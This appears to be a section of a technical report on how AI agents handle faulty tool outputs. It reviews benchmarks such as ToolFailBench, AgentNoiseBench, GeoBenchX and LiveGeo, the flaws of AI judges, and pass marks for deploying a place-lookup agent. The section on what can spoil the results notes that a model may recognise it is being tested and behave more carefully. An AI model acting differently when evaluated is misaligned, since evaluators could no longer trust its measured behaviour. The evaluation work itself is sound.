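Published benchmarks differ on what an agent should do when a tool contradicts its memory. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave models 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate in which the tool returned a value that differed from the one a model had probably memorised. A model failed if it ignored the tool's value. Another 250 tasks needed no tool, and a model failed those if it called one.

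Grok 4.3, the best of 19 models, used the tool properly in 86.3% of the tasks that required it. All but the two Llama models failed most often by not calling the tool, which happened in 12 to 29% of tasks. These 17 models ignored a returned value in only 0.7 to 5.5% of tasks. On the tasks that needed no tool, Llama 3.1 70B called one 78% of the time, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B never did.

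In both the 750 tasks and the corrupted searches by Yang and colleagues, a tool returns a plausible value that contradicts what the model remembers. Soni counts repeating that value as success, while Yang and colleagues count it as adoption. A model can't do well on both unless something in the situation shows whether the tool is right. The gazetteer test therefore needs both correct and faulty records, and an independent source that can show whether the record is correct in at least some runs.

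Other benchmarks reward agents for doubting their inputs, or at least for coping with faulty ones. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds unclear or contradictory user requests to tasks in customer service, everyday errands and search. It also adds five kinds of tool faults, including failed calls, incomplete replies and wrong facts, but keeps every task solvable. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without disturbances, 72% with confusing user requests and 61% with unreliable tools.

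Failed calls did the most damage in that benchmark, although agents notice them more easily than wrong values. An agent can recognise that a tool is broken and still be unable to finish the task without it. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered 15,456 cases at different stages of a tool call and found that agents were weakest at handling altered tool output.

Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025), in *GeoBenchX*, tested a third skill, which is recognising that a task can't be done. Of their 202 mapping tasks, 98 had no solution with the data and tools provided, and the agent was supposed to reject them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the trade-off between solving and rejecting is still instructive:

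| Model | Solvable tasks solved | Unsolvable tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 21% | 76% |

Over all 202 tasks, o3-mini scores 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 45%. If only 5% of the tasks were unsolvable, Claude would lead by 52% to 24%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks, just as the score on a gazetteer test would depend on the mix of correct and faulty records if it combined results for both.

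Newer geographic benchmarks are harder but don't fill the gap. Unlike GeoBenchX, *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) removed clearly unsolvable questions, which cut its set from 132 to 101. Pothuri and colleagues collected 349 tasks from an online forum for mapping professionals. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 53 spatial analysis tasks with 117 working tools.

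*LiveGeo* (2026), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, comes closest to the problem of outdated records. It has 1,237 tasks in a simulation of six real cities. The best agent succeeded in only 38.0% of attempts to identify a described place or find one that met the user's needs. When roads, opening hours or the weather changed during a task, performance fell by 70 to 79%, largely because agents didn't look again. But the simulation's tools report its current state correctly, so the benchmark tests whether agents rely on old evidence rather than whether they accept wrong records.

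### What can spoil the results

AI judges can miss an effect almost completely. Gurram changed one detail in each agent's first tool call, so that the agent might receive the weather for Manchester instead of London, an error much like getting the wrong El Triángulo. A program that checked the answers against the correct data found that the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When three AI judges voted on the same runs, the measured rise was only 2.5 points. The judges had seen a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the right answer.

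People made similar mistakes with the same descriptions. Three annotators agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18 of 85 cases. When Gurram checked those 18 against the tool data, the program was right in 16, the people were right in none, and two were unclear. Answer keys also need checking, since 38% of the stored solutions in this benchmark contradicted the question.

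He and colleagues found another weakness in AI judges. Even when told what the planted fault was, one judge wrongly marked the agent as having relied on the false value in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had not. It made the same mistake in 5 of 32 runs without a fault. The judge seems to have confused the presence of an error with reliance on it. A developer who uses a judge for detection and disclosure should therefore check its verdicts by hand on faulty runs that the agent handled well, not only on clean runs and obvious failures.

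An agent's results also vary from run to run. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 84% of the time for one Claude model, but only 42% for three others. Comparing each faulty run with a single fault-free run, without allowing for this variation, would have made three of the four kinds of fault look more harmful than they were.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Wang and colleagues tuned theirs to mislead a strong model as much as possible, so their results probably overstate the effect of ordinary faults. The gazetteer test also contains natural faults, so the developer can check for a difference by comparing how often the agent adopts natural and planted errors of about the same size. Real failures also have a different mix of causes. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) examined 68 wrong answers from an agent with map tools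 and traced 46% to incomplete or poor data and 34% to search results that didn't match the request. A test made up only of shifted points would miss both kinds of failure.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and become more careful. Asking each test question in a separate conversation makes this less likely, since an agent that sees ten broken records in a row has good reason to suspect the eleventh. Using ordinary wording and mixing the test questions with real ones from users also help. How much recognition would change the results for place records is unknown. Comparing the test results with logged answers from real use, where someone has verified the location, would give some idea.

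Memory can distort the results even when the answer key doesn't come from a gazetteer. If a model has memorised the faulty point, it will seem to trust the tool even though it would have given the same answer without it. The runs without a tool reveal such cases, which the developer should report separately. Pothuri and colleagues reduced the problem by moving each forum question to a different area with new data, so that no published answer existed. A gazetteer test has to use real villages, but the developer can favour ones that are rarely mentioned online.

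### What result would justify deployment

There is no accepted pass mark, so the limits below are judgements, and a developer should adjust them according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

For a travel app that tells visitors roughly how far apart villages are, an error of 1 km is harmless, so only the runs with errors of 20 km or more count. If 1% of records are that wrong and the agent passes on 30% of them without a warning, three answers in 1,000 will be badly wrong. That seems tolerable when the usual result is a wasted trip. False alarms are the bigger problem here. At a rate of 10%, 99 visitors in 1,000 would get a needless warning and only seven a justified one. Limiting the rate to 2% would reduce the needless warnings to about 20. The agent should also have a smaller final error than a plain lookup on the same places, or the extra checks are not worthwhile.

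An agent that helps send ambulances to villages needs a much stricter limit, such as at most one answer in 1,000 that is off by more than 2 km and carries no warning. If 5% of the gazetteer's records are that wrong, the agent can pass on at most 2% of them without a warning. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, the developer would need to test it on about 150 different faulty records and find that it passes on none of them without a warning. If it passed on even one in a test of 200, the developer could no longer be 95% confident.

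False alarms matter less here, as long as someone can check them. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a dispatcher would have to confirm about 144 locations in every 1,000, including nearly all of the wrong ones. That may be acceptable if the caller is still on the line and can describe the place.

An agent that relies only on its model's judgement is unlikely to pass the stricter test, given that the four large commercial models Yang and colleagues tested adopted about half of the plausible search errors. An agent with checks in code and an independent map might pass where such a map exists. A pass would apply only to the country and the version of the agent tested. An agent that passes in Norway could fail in Honduras, where more records are wrong and there may be no second source to reveal the errors.
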